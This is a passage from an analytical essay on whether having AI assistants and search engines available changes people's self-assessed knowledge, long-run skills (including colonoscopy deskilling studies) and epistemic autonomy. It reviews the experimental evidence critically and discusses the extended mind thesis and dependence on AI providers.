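Suppose someone would score 40% alone and 95% with the assistant, and she estimates 51%. She could have reached that estimate by giving the assistant a weight of 0.2, or by ignoring the assistant and overestimating her memory by 11 points. A single rating can't distinguish the two, although only the second is a mistake about her memory. If the question was "how well could you explain this?", giving the assistant some weight may not be a mistake at all, because in ordinary life she could look it up.

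The most deflating explanation of the 2015 results is that people who had just been searching may have taken the question to mean how well they could explain something with the internet. Fisher and colleagues tried to rule this out by having people choose which of several brain scans would look most like their own brain as they answered. Searchers chose scans with more activity. But I doubt most people have firm views about what a brain does while someone reads a search result, so their choice could reflect the same reading of the question. The predictions Ward collected are stronger evidence, because he told people they would have no outside help.

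A better test would vary *t* without changing people's memories. Some participants would have an assistant that covers the subject, and others would have one that covers only something irrelevant, such as cookery. If people count the tool when they rate their knowledge, their ratings should be higher when it covers the subject. The filtered searches come close to this test, and ratings rose even though the internet was no use for those few minutes. But participants knew that the internet normally has answers, and may have been counting what it usually provides.

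Flanagin and Lew's second experiment shows how much ratings of general ability can differ from predictions. All 266 participants first answered the quiz on their own. Some then searched for the answers, some were given them without searching, and the rest saw no answers until after the questionnaire.

| Average rating | Searched | Received the answers | Saw no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own memory, out of 5 | 3.70 | 3.38 | 3.36 |
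| Own thinking ability, out of 5 | 3.91 | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Own ability to find information, out of 5 | 4.28 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| Predicted score without a search engine | 67% | 65% | 64% |

Searching raised people's opinion of their memory, even though they had just seen how much they could remember. It didn't clearly raise the score they predicted. Searchers predicted scores 3 points higher than people who saw no answers, but the approximate 95% interval runs from −2.5 to 8.6, so a modest rise is still possible. Perhaps people who have taken the quiz unaided know roughly how they will do on the next one, and searching mainly raises their confidence on vaguer questions, such as whether they have a good memory.

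In the row for thinking ability, people who searched rated themselves no higher than people who saw no answers, and people who received the answers rated themselves lower than both groups. This pattern doesn't fit the idea that people's self-ratings were inflated. Perhaps receiving the answers made people feel that their own work had been graded.

A third experiment, with 472 people and the same procedure, asked participants how they had done on the quiz compared with others. This time it didn't matter whether they had searched for the answers or simply received them. Seeing the answers made estimates more accurate among the best quarter of participants, who actually stood at about the 87th percentile. Those who saw the answers placed themselves at about the 83rd, and those who didn't at the 72nd. Participants in the second-lowest quarter, who actually stood at around the 35th percentile,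 placed themselves at the 57th to 60th after seeing the answers and at the 49th without them.

Flanagin and Lew suggest that the availability of online information makes people feel superior. But the participants had all seen the right answers to the questions they were judging, so they could check how well they had done. The strong participants learned that they had done well, but the weaker ones didn't learn that they had done badly. Hindsight may explain this, because people who have read an answer can easily believe they nearly had it.

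### Whether AI assistants do the same

An AI assistant may have a larger effect than a search engine because it gives a complete answer, often in words close to those of the question, and the user doesn't have to pick it out of a web page that someone else clearly wrote. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know what they can easily get by questioning an AI, and predicts that such illusions will grow as access gets easier. This is a conjecture, and the opposite is also plausible, since the experience of conversing with an assistant may make it harder to forget that the answer came from elsewhere.

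The limited evidence is mixed. *Mind or Machine?*, a study of search through digital agents, found that people who used agents didn't overrate themselves as people do after an ordinary search, and that humanlike agents may even have lowered their self-ratings. A 2025 study of cognitive self-esteem with search tools suggests the opposite. If humanlike agents did lower ratings, source confusion is a natural explanation, because people rarely mistake another person's remark for their own memory. People may also have compared themselves with the agent and judged themselves less knowledgeable. The result is hard to reconcile with Sloman and Rabb's, in which people rated themselves higher even though the knowledge plainly belonged to others. The conflict is smaller if, as the Chinese data suggest, the difference in Sloman and Rabb's study came mainly from learning that nobody knew.

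All of these people had used the agent or tool before they rated themselves. Researchers have barely tested how an available but unused assistant affects people's estimates of their own knowledge. The closest evidence is from Ward's uninstructed group, who could have searched and whose self-ratings didn't rise.

The best-known finding about AI and self-assessment concerns people's performance with the tool. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2026), 246 people solved 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. They scored about 3 points higher than a reference population that had worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

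These participants had consulted ChatGPT on the questions they were judging, so their overestimate can't be distinguished from an effect of consulting it. They also overestimated their scores with ChatGPT's help, not their unaided knowledge. To estimate those scores, they had to judge how often ChatGPT had been right and how often they had caught its mistakes. Someone could do this badly and still have an accurate idea of how they would do alone. The same limitation applies to the raised confidence among people who saw an AI's answers to film questions and reasoning puzzles.

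People often overrate themselves on reasoning tests even without AI, and the study had no group that estimated its scores after working alone, so we can't tell how much of the 4-point overestimate is due to AI. Participants who knew more about AI were less accurate about their scores. They may have trusted ChatGPT more because they understood it better, but knowing how a language model works doesn't help much in spotting which of its 20 answers are wrong, because that requires working through the logic problems.

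## Whether short-run changes build up over years

Most of the experiments described so far took place in a single session. The changes in thinking they found might end with the session, or might recur daily for years and leave people less knowledgeable or less capable. For a lasting loss to build up, the change has to keep recurring as people get used to the tool, it has to reduce the practice that maintains their knowledge or skill, and the loss must not be offset by gains such as learning from the tool's answers.

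The effects in earlier sections meet these conditions to different degrees. A phone on the desk may slightly lower working-memory scores, but it displaces no practice, so the effect should end once the phone is out of the room. Studying less because a list will be available does displace practice. If Ana does this with everything she reads, she will know fewer facts in ten years, though missing one fact doesn't make her much worse at learning the next. Cutting short her attempts at hard problems could do more damage, because each attempt exercises an ability she needs for other problems.

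### A simple model of skill

Suppose a test measures Ana's skill at mental arithmetic in points out of 100. If *S<sub>t</sub>* is her skill this year, *f* the fraction she forgets in a year and *P* the number of points that a year's practice adds, her skill next year is

$$S_{t+1} = S_t - fS_t + P$$

Her skill stops changing when practice adds as much each year as she forgets. This happens at a skill level of *P*/*f*, where *P* is the number of points practice adds each year and *f* is the fraction of her skill she forgets. If practice adds 16 points a year and she forgets a fifth of her skill, that level is 80.

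If she practises a fifth less because help is available, practice adds only 12.8 points a year. Her skill drops to 76.8 after one year and 74.2 after two, and eventually settles at 64, a fifth lower than before. The decline levels off because she forgets fewer points each year as her skill falls. The rate of forgetting affects how long the decline takes but not how far it goes. Half the decline takes about three years in this example. If she had been stable at 80 but forgot only 5% a year, it would take more than 13 years.

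The model leaves out one effect that would reduce Ana's loss of skill and another that would increase it. First, people often improve faster when they have more to learn. If a year of full practice adds 80% of the points Ana is missing, and a year with a fifth less practice adds 64% of them, her skill settles at 76.2 with the reduced practice. Second, someone whose skill is slipping may turn to help more often. If every 10 points Ana loses cut her practice by a further 5% of its original amount, her skill settles at 53.3.

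| Years after practice falls by a fifth | Simple model | Faster learning when skill is low | More reliance when skill is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 76.8 |
| 2 | 74.2 | 76.3 | 74.0 |
| 5 | 69.2 | 76.2 | 67.4 |
| 10 | 65.7 | 76.2 | 60.8 |
| Eventually | 64 | 76.2 | 53.3 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why short studies are a poor guide to long-run effects. Ana's skill after one year is the same in all three cases, so even a perfect measurement then couldn't distinguish a small lasting loss from a large one.

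The lost practice could come from consulting the tool, from its availability, or from both. Suppose Ana consults the tool on a share *c* of occasions, gets no practice on those, and puts a share *e* less effort into the rest. She keeps (1 − *c*)(1 − *e*) of her practice. If she consults it 15% of the time and tries 6% less hard otherwise, she loses about a fifth of her practice, and availability accounts for about a quarter of that loss. Someone who never consults the tool would lose only 6%. The experiments on decliners were too imprecise to rule out a 6% loss of practice, which in the simple model would eventually lower their skill by 6%.

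### Whether reliance feeds itself

In the last column of the table, Ana relies on help more as her skill falls, which lowers her skill further. Experiments have tested a related idea, that using a tool makes people more likely to use it again. In a 2017 paper in *Memory*, Storm, Stone and Benjamin found that people who had used the internet to answer one set of questions were more likely to use it for a second set, even though the second set was easier. *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) describes a similar result by Wang and colleagues, who found that a short period of search training gave people a stronger impulse to search when they couldn't answer a question.

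Yu and colleagues found the same pattern with a chatbot in the third study mentioned earlier, which was preregistered and had 592 participants. People who had to start with AI chose it more often afterwards than people who had to start alone. Another group, who first filled in a personality questionnaire instead of doing tasks, later used AI about as often as those who had started alone. So the gap arose because using AI increased later use, not because working alone reduced it.

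Using AI also made people less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although those who chose AI for the later tasks took about 7 seconds longer. If people don't notice that a tool is slowing them down, experience won't stop them from using it too much. But Yu and colleagues measured the later choices immediately and acknowledge that these choices may reflect inertia. Participants may also have taken the compulsory AI tasks as a hint about how the researchers wanted them to work. It is unknown whether the habit would last until the next day.

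People who have used AI sometimes judge its effects more accurately than people who haven't. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes asked students how much access to AI while learning affected their score on a later ten-question test. Students who had learned without AI thought it would have given them 2.5 more correct answers, while those who had used it estimated a gain of 0.3, close to the actual effect of about 0.4. Perhaps people can learn from experience how much a tool teaches them but find it harder to notice how long they spend typing prompts.

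People who are less confident in their skill may also rely on AI more. In a fractions experiment reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), people who were less confident of managing without AI asked it for complete answers more often and did worse on a later unaided test. This is a correlation, and the confidence ratings may simply reflect how good people already were at fractions.

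All this evidence is about the effects of earlier use. Everyone in the last part of Yu and colleagues' study could use the chatbot, so the differences between groups can't come from whether it was available. Having an assistant on the screen for months might gradually make people turn to it more, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence on lasting effects comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The AI then switched on or off automatically depending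 on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its introduction, to let doctors get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

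This is a large fall for such experienced doctors in so short a time, and the study's design leaves room for other explanations. Dates determined who had AI during the later period, but the split between the earlier and later periods wasn't random. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been busier, or the patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

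Detection with the AI switched on was also lower, at 25.3%, than before the AI was introduced, although after adjustment that difference could be due to chance. In randomised trials, such systems have raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. Fewer adenomas among the later patients would have lowered detection both with and without AI, but less attentive doctors might have had the same effect, so this result doesn't decide between the two explanations.

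Other results are equally hard to interpret. Detection fell by 15 points among the five women and by 3 among the 14 men, so a few doctors may account for much of the change. The two centres with the highest earlier rates also had the largest falls, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, hardly changed. Budzyń and colleagues had no records of how long doctors spent looking, which might have shown whether the doctors were making less effort.

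In a 2025 letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues suggest that doctors may redirect their attention when AI reliably does part of a job. They might, for example, watch each frame less closely and work harder at bringing the whole bowel wall into view. This shift becomes dangerous if nobody makes sure that doctors can still work without the AI. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians only in the Budzyń study, and lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

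A longer study in Norway found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the Norwegian and Polish rates aren't directly comparable.

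| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but their later patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Adjusting for such differences, their detection was about the same as before AI. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall to roughly 23%, almost as large a drop as the Polish one, so the study is evidence against a big loss but doesn't rule one out. The Norwegian measure also wouldn't show any decline in finding very small polyps.

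Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss might then be temporary. On days with the AI off, the Polish doctors also knew it would be back, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. If expecting the AI to return makes doctors less vigilant, detection should fall in Poland and recover in Norway, even if nobody has lost any skill. But recent use of AI would produce the same pattern, and the studies also differ in country, patients, AI system and measure.

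Neither study isolates the effect of availability, because all the doctors had worked with AI. They hadn't strictly consulted it, though, since it marked the screen automatically. To separate expectation from use, a study would need a group of doctors who expect an AI system but have never worked with it. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection didn't decline after AI was introduced. But doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss.

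### Search, study and longer records

Gong and Yang pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles on the effects of heavy internet search, with 30,889 participants. They report a moderate average effect, which was 0.73 standard deviations in studies of mental load and 0.91 in studies of people's confidence in their own memory and thinking. These figures do not measure damage to memory from years of searching, though damage of that size would be alarming.

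The pooled results don't measure whether short-run changes build up over years, because the studies examine very different things. They cover the 2011 experiments on saved statements, phones and working memory, reading exams on screen, tablets in physics lessons, and problematic internet use among teenagers, so an average across them has no clear meaning. Individual results range from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations, and the upper figure is implausibly large for almost any effect in psychology.

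Some of the studies are experiments, which can establish a short-run cause but provide little evidence about years of use. Others compare heavier and lighter internet users, and a correlation between use and memory could have several explanations. Heavy searching may weaken memory, but people with weak memories may also search more, just as they set more reminders. Age, education and work could affect both searching and memory. Gong and Yang say that the effect is stronger in people who have used the internet before, but they don't list earlier use among the factors they tested.

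A randomised trial avoids the problem that people who choose to search may differ from those who don't. Gong and Yang describe one by Slegers and colleagues, in which learning to use the internet had no detectable effect on the cognitive abilities of older people with no previous experience of it. These participants had decades of practice at remembering without the internet, so the result may not apply to people who have always had it.

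In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, something seems to have offset the loss. The 210 students spent up to 35 minutes learning about a topic such as gene editing, some with AI and some without, and then all took a test without help. Those with AI access scored 6.3 percentage points higher, or 0.25 standard deviations. A week later, they were still 3.7 points ahead on another unaided test. The paper gives this later advantage as 0.20 standard deviations in one place and 0.27 in another.

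Students who had been allowed AI were more likely to cheat on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about 40% of these students' immediate advantage. The rest could still be real learning, since 44% of the students with access said they had used AI to explain difficult concepts. Students who mainly used AI to draft text wrote better essays at the time, but that advantage had disappeared a week later. In the model, explanations can make up for lost practice, but having AI write the text may just replace that practice.

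The test scores average the after-effects of using the AI with any effect on students who had it but didn't use it. They are weak evidence about the effect of availability and no evidence about the effect of repeated use. A student who gains from one session could still lose over a year if she stopped attempting difficult reading by herself.

Fan describes several studies that lasted longer or covered more people. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with unrestricted chatbot use scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores fell on later supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones.

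Of the studies here, the platform study comes closest to measuring a long-run effect of access, because ChatGPT became available to everyone, including students who never used it. But it can't separate those students from the users, and other things changed over the same period. The rise in unsupervised scores suggests that many students were using AI to answer. Yao (2026) found that competitive programmers whose practice appeared to rely on AI improved less if they used it in place of their own work, but not if they used it alongside that work. People choose how to practise, so motivation could explain part of this difference. Fan concludes that it isn't possible to tell from existing data whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

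### Attempts to counter the effects

One way to protect practice is to have people try a problem before they consult anything. Akgun and Toker (2024), in *Evaluating the Effect of Pretesting with Conversational AI on Retention*, tested this in a university statistics course. Students had learned a simple version of the chi-square test and then faced a problem that needed a more complex one. Half tried it alone before opening ChatGPT, while the rest could use ChatGPT immediately. On a later test, those who had first tried the problem alone averaged 92%, and the others averaged 79%.

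That is a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large. The paper's figure of 8.59 is the standard deviation of the scores, not the size of the effect. The analysis included only 60 students, so the true benefit could well be smaller. The researchers also excluded students who didn't answer the questions in the first attempt, which could have removed less diligent students from that group alone. Still, the result agrees with earlier work by Giebl and colleagues, who found that people remembered more if they tried to solve a problem before searching Google, especially if they already knew something about the topic.

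Maier and colleagues tried giving people feedback on their reliance on an AI assistant. In their preregistered experiment, 704 people practised ten fraction problems and then solved six without help. The assistant offered guidance by default and gave complete answers only when asked. After each practice problem, some people saw a short message describing how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. Others earned more points for correct answers if they had asked for less help, and some had both.

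| Condition | Practice problems with a complete answer requested | Correct on unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for using less help | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by half. Maier and colleagues used one-tailed tests, as planned. Two-tailed tests would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.06, so the benefit is plausible but uncertain. Feedback only brought people back to about the level of those who had never had AI. The points scheme made people use the assistant less, but didn't significantly reduce requests for complete answers or improve test scores.

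Feedback may work by interrupting a run of requests for complete answers. After one such request, people without feedback made another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people who received feedback. Making people work alone for a while may not break the habit. In Yu and colleagues' study, people who had done two tasks alone used AI no less afterwards than people who had done none.

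AI access without feedback did no significant harm in this experiment, although the range of plausible effects is wide. Liu and colleagues did find harm with similar problems, and Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask explicitly for an answer protected their participants. About three in ten people in the AI-only group never used the assistant, but the experiment doesn't show how they would have done without access to it. Feedback on requests can't correct a loss of effort on problems where people don't ask for help. Having to write down an answer first might correct it, if people take the attempt seriously when they know help is coming.

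Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors regularly work with the AI off, on a schedule, and that their performance be checked separately with and without it. In the model, unaided work would restore some of the lost practice. But almost half of the Polish examinations after the AI's introduction were already done without it, and detection fell in those examinations. If AI caused the fall, regular days without AI were not enough to prevent the decline. Doctors may also need to find out what they missed on those days.

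## What this means for epistemic autonomy

Epistemic autonomy is the ability and disposition to form and govern one's beliefs by one's own judgment, including about when to rely on others. A doctor who finds fewer growths when the AI is off has lost some skill, at least for a while, but she has not necessarily lost autonomy. She might have handed over part of her work for good reasons and still govern her beliefs well. She might also keep all her skills but lose some autonomy, if habit rather than judgment determines when she uses them.

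### Self-government and self-sufficiency

Philosophers disagree about how much independence autonomy requires. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Matheson and Lougheed's collection on the subject, quotes Elizabeth Fricker's description of a supposed ideal, a person who accepts only what she has found out for herself. Fricker doesn't recommend this, and thinks anyone like us who tried it would be paranoid, incoherent or badly lacking in ability. By the standard of that ideal, Ana gave up her autonomy when she first believed a teacher, long before she had an AI assistant.

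In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) explains why relying on experts can be rational. Suppose a cancer researcher tells Ana that a drug doesn't work. Ana has no evidence about the drug and might not understand the studies, but she has good reason to think the researcher has done the necessary work. Hardwig argues that this gives her a good reason to believe the claim. If it didn't, he says, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

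Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment and collecting the data took about 100 person-years, and one group spent another 60 analysing about a third of the results. Nobody could have done the experiment alone, and many contributors to such a paper don't know how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that a person who insisted on autonomy in every subject would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, though she can still think for herself in some subjects she chooses.

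Linda Zagzebski argues that deferring to someone can itself be an exercise of autonomy. According to Baril's review of her book *Epistemic Authority*, a person is justified in deferring if they conscientiously judge that the authority's belief is more likely to survive their own later reflection than one they work out themselves. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities, so an AI assistant could presumably be one too.

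Baril doubts that this reasoning covers every subject. In moral and religious matters, understanding one's own reasons may be part of living well. If so, Ana might lose something by thinking less about whether to eat meat, even if the assistant's advice is good, though she loses little by leaving the date of the Suez Canal to it. Most experiments on availability use trivia, puzzles or word lists, so we can learn little from them about the subjects where thinking for oneself may matter most.

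J. Adam Carter goes further and argues that knowledge itself requires autonomy. *Autonomous knowledge*, Tweedt's (2022) review of Carter's book, describes two women who believe that Tiro was Cicero's scribe. Ann read it in a book, while scientists brainwashed Beth into believing it. Carter holds that only Ann knows it. On his account, a belief isn't autonomous if it was formed in a way that bypassed the person's own abilities and left her unable to give it up easily. Tweedt objects that a device could implant a belief but leave the person free to drop it when she meets contrary evidence. That belief would pass Carter's test, although it seems no more autonomous than Beth's.

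An unconsulted assistant doesn't implant anything, so it could leave all of Ana's beliefs autonomous in Carter's sense. It might still change how many beliefs she forms by her own efforts, and how well she forms them. To find that kind of loss, we have to look at her abilities and habits as well as her individual beliefs.

### What an available tool could change

A person who governs her own beliefs needs to be able to work things out, an ability that could decline over years if she practices less. She also needs to be inclined to try, since an ability she never uses does little for her. She needs to know her own limits accurately, because Zagzebski's test requires her to compare herself with the source. And she needs to control when she relies on the tool, so that she has a reason for using it and can stop when that reason no longer holds.

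People's estimates of their own knowledge and of a tool's usefulness can change separately, and sometimes the changes offset each other. If having the internet leads Ana to overestimate her own knowledge, she may consult it too little. If she overestimates how much time an assistant saves, she may consult it too much. Knowing one's limits helps with both mistakes, which fits the argument in *Epistemic Autonomy & Intellectual Humility* that the two virtues support each other. Knowing one's limits also includes being able to say "I don't know", which people do less often when an AI gives them an answer.

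Making less effort doesn't by itself show a loss of control. Schooler and Storm's participants relied on the computer only when it had proved reliable. Someone who governs her own reliance should do the same, although the participants may not have done so deliberately. It would be more worrying if people made less effort whether or not the tool was reliable.

### The argument for concern

*LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of people who ask chatbots personal questions, raises the possibility that people will hand over the work of forming and revising their beliefs if answers are always available and readily trusted. *Position* (2026), an article on AI as part of the self, argues that people who treat a chatbot as an oracle leave it to decide which evidence counts, in addition to handing over memory work, whereas with a search engine they had to compare sources themselves.

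Both arguments are mainly about people who ask the AI something. An argument that covers people who don't ask needs more premises:

| Premise | Kind | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Having an assistant within reach makes people try less hard to work things out, even on questions they don't ask it. | Empirical | Less effort in a randomly chosen group that has an assistant but hasn't yet consulted it |
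| Over years, trying less weakens their ability or inclination to think for themselves. | Empirical | A long trial that measures unaided performance and how often people choose to try |
| People don't notice this, or can't correct it when they do. | Empirical | Reliance that stays the same when its costs change, even after feedback |
| A decline of this kind is a loss of autonomy, and it matters even if people's beliefs remain accurate. | Philosophical | An argument about what autonomy is and why it is valuable |

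If all four are true, it follows that an assistant can harm people's epistemic autonomy while they leave it unused.

The argument needs the premise about not noticing. Someone who knowingly lets her long division skills decline because she owns a calculator has chosen where to think for herself, as Hardwig says people can, and she still governs her beliefs. The case is different if she never made that choice, or if she now wants to do the division herself but keeps reaching for the calculator.

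People who care only about having true beliefs will reject the last premise, at least for a tool that is always right. One reply is that people also want to understand things. As Matheson and Lougheed point out, a person can learn many truths from a reliable source without seeing how they fit together. This reply is stronger for questions about why a war began than for questions about when it began.

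### Whether an unopened tool can be part of the mind

A more radical response is that people do less in their heads but have lost nothing. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that thinking can take place partly outside the body. They discuss Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Imagining a shape turned by 90 degrees takes about a second, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape, we would call that part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the screen differently.

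Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers. The philosopher Gertler, a critic of the view, considers this claim about belief more contentious than the one about thinking.

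If Clark and Chalmers are right, having information available can be part of knowing it. Students who remember fewer saved statements may have moved some of their knowledge to the computer instead of losing it. People who count the internet when they rate their own knowledge may not be overrating it. And an experiment that promises a tool but withholds it before the test may underestimate what people know, as a memory test would if it took away Otto's notebook.

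Whether this applies to a chatbot depends on how closely the chatbot resembles Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers say Otto's case is clear partly because the notebook is a constant in his life. A chatbot on a phone is nearly always within reach, but Otto also rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant. Clark and Chalmers write that if a person often acts without consulting a source, or sometimes answers "I don't know" instead, its contents count less clearly as her beliefs. People who decline to consult an available chatbot behave this way, so the extended-mind defence is weakest for them. It works better for someone who nearly always consults the chatbot but has not yet done so on this occasion.

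Retrieval must also be easy, and a chatbot seems to meet this condition because it can usually supply a date in seconds. But Otto's address is already written down, whereas a chatbot composes its answer when someone asks and may answer differently the next time. If it would give Ana 1869 tonight and 1859 tomorrow, it is hard to say which year she believes while the chatbot is closed.

Otto also automatically endorses what he reads. People often do this with chatbots too. In Shaw and Nave's study, participants followed most of the wrong answers they received. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that people should not automatically accept a language model's answers, so someone who uses one well doesn't meet the condition of automatic endorsement. The model is then something she consults rather than an extension of her mind. The article prefers Hernández-Orallo and Vold's idea of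 "AI extenders", which doesn't have this requirement. It lists their risks as losing the extended ability, becoming dependent and being manipulated.

People usually trust their own memories automatically, even though memories can be wrong. A chatbot that was as reliable as memory on some subject might deserve the same trust on that subject.

Finally, Otto had consciously accepted the address when he wrote it down. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether belief requires such acceptance, but it matters for autonomy because that is when Otto used his own judgment. When Ana automatically accepts a chatbot's new answer, she may never have judged the claim. The chatbot comes closer to Otto's notebook if it retrieves notes she wrote herself. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes a resemblance between the extended mind and language models that look up stored material before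 they answer, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*.

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail on several of these points unless a person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. That description probably fits more people now.

### The main objection to the extended mind

Critics object that a thing can affect someone's thinking without being part of it. A pen helps a person do a long sum, but that doesn't show the pen is part of her mind. Adams and Aizawa made this objection in 2001, and a later defence of their position appears in *The Extended Mind* (Menary, 2010), a collection with the same title as the original article.

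Clark and Chalmers reply that the notebook counts because of the role it plays, not merely because Otto is connected to it. Anyone who denies that he has the belief must find an important difference between him and Inga. They can't just point out that her information is inside her head, because whether that matters is the point in dispute. A critic could say that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers answer that this adds a needless step to every explanation of what he does, since he uses the notebook as routinely as Inga uses her memory.

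The reply is less convincing for Ana. Saying that she believes the assistant can tell her the date is useful because it explains why she types a question and why she might doubt the answer. It also fits the fact that she sometimes answers the question herself and sometimes doesn't bother to ask.

Defending AI assistants by appeal to the extended mind requires evidence that people who still have an assistant consult it when it is relevant and perform at least as well as people without one. If having an assistant available makes people do worse on questions they never ask it, they haven't simply moved their knowledge to the assistant, because they answered without using it.

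### Dependence on a provider

Otto owns his notebook and writes the entries himself, whereas Ana's assistant probably belongs to a company that can change its answers, raise its price or withdraw it. Clark and Chalmers discuss the worry that people can easily be separated from their tools, and reply that brains also stop working properly during sleep or drunkenness. That is a good answer to occasional interruptions, but it is less reassuring if the loss is permanent and someone else decides when it happens.

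This dependence matters even while the assistant is idle. Matheson and Lougheed mention that C. A. J. Coady counts freedom from interference and domination as part of intellectual autonomy. In one tradition of political philosophy, a person dominates another by having unchecked power over her, even if he never uses it. If Ana could no longer manage without her assistant, its provider would have some power of this kind over her even before changing anything.

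How much Ana would be harmed by losing her assistant depends on what she can still do alone. In the earlier model of mental arithmetic, she eventually lost 16 points of skill because she practised less. If her assistant is unavailable one day in a hundred, that loss lowers her performance by only 0.16 points a day on average. If the provider withdraws it for good, she performs 16 points worse every day until she relearns the skill or finds a replacement. A second provider or a model that runs on her own computer would reduce this risk.

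A change to the assistant's answers is harder to guard against, because Ana may not notice it. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto, physically identical to Otto, whose notebook gives the museum's address as 51st Street. They conclude that the two men have different beliefs. If an assistant can hold Ana's beliefs as the notebook holds Otto's, an update could change what she believes while she sleeps. If it can't, the update changes only what she would come to believe by asking. Either way, the provider has acted without giving her a reason to change her mind.

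Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe a notebook entry that someone had tampered with, but they suggest that interfering with a person's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* considers what their thesis implies for a right to mental integrity. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that the moral claim doesn't depend on the thesis. Even if an AI system only supports someone's thinking from outside, anyone who disrupts it needs a justification proportionate to what they cut off.

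Hardwig's account also allows for this worry, since a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome or isn't acting in good faith. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments for themselves. A company that earns money from what its assistant recommends has such a stake. Ana is better protected if she keeps enough knowledge to recognise a bad answer, and changing providers wouldn't give her that knowledge.

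It is clear without a psychology experiment that providers have this power. Judging how much it matters does require evidence, particularly about how quickly long-term users notice altered answers and how well they recover when they lose the tool.

### System 0 and cognitive surrender

*Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside interests are already entering people's thinking through AI. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). The paper uses "System 0" for AI that selects and arranges information before either begins. One of its examples is the AI summary in Google's search results. The paper treats System 0 as an extension of the user's mind, though it says that not all AI is integrated this closely.

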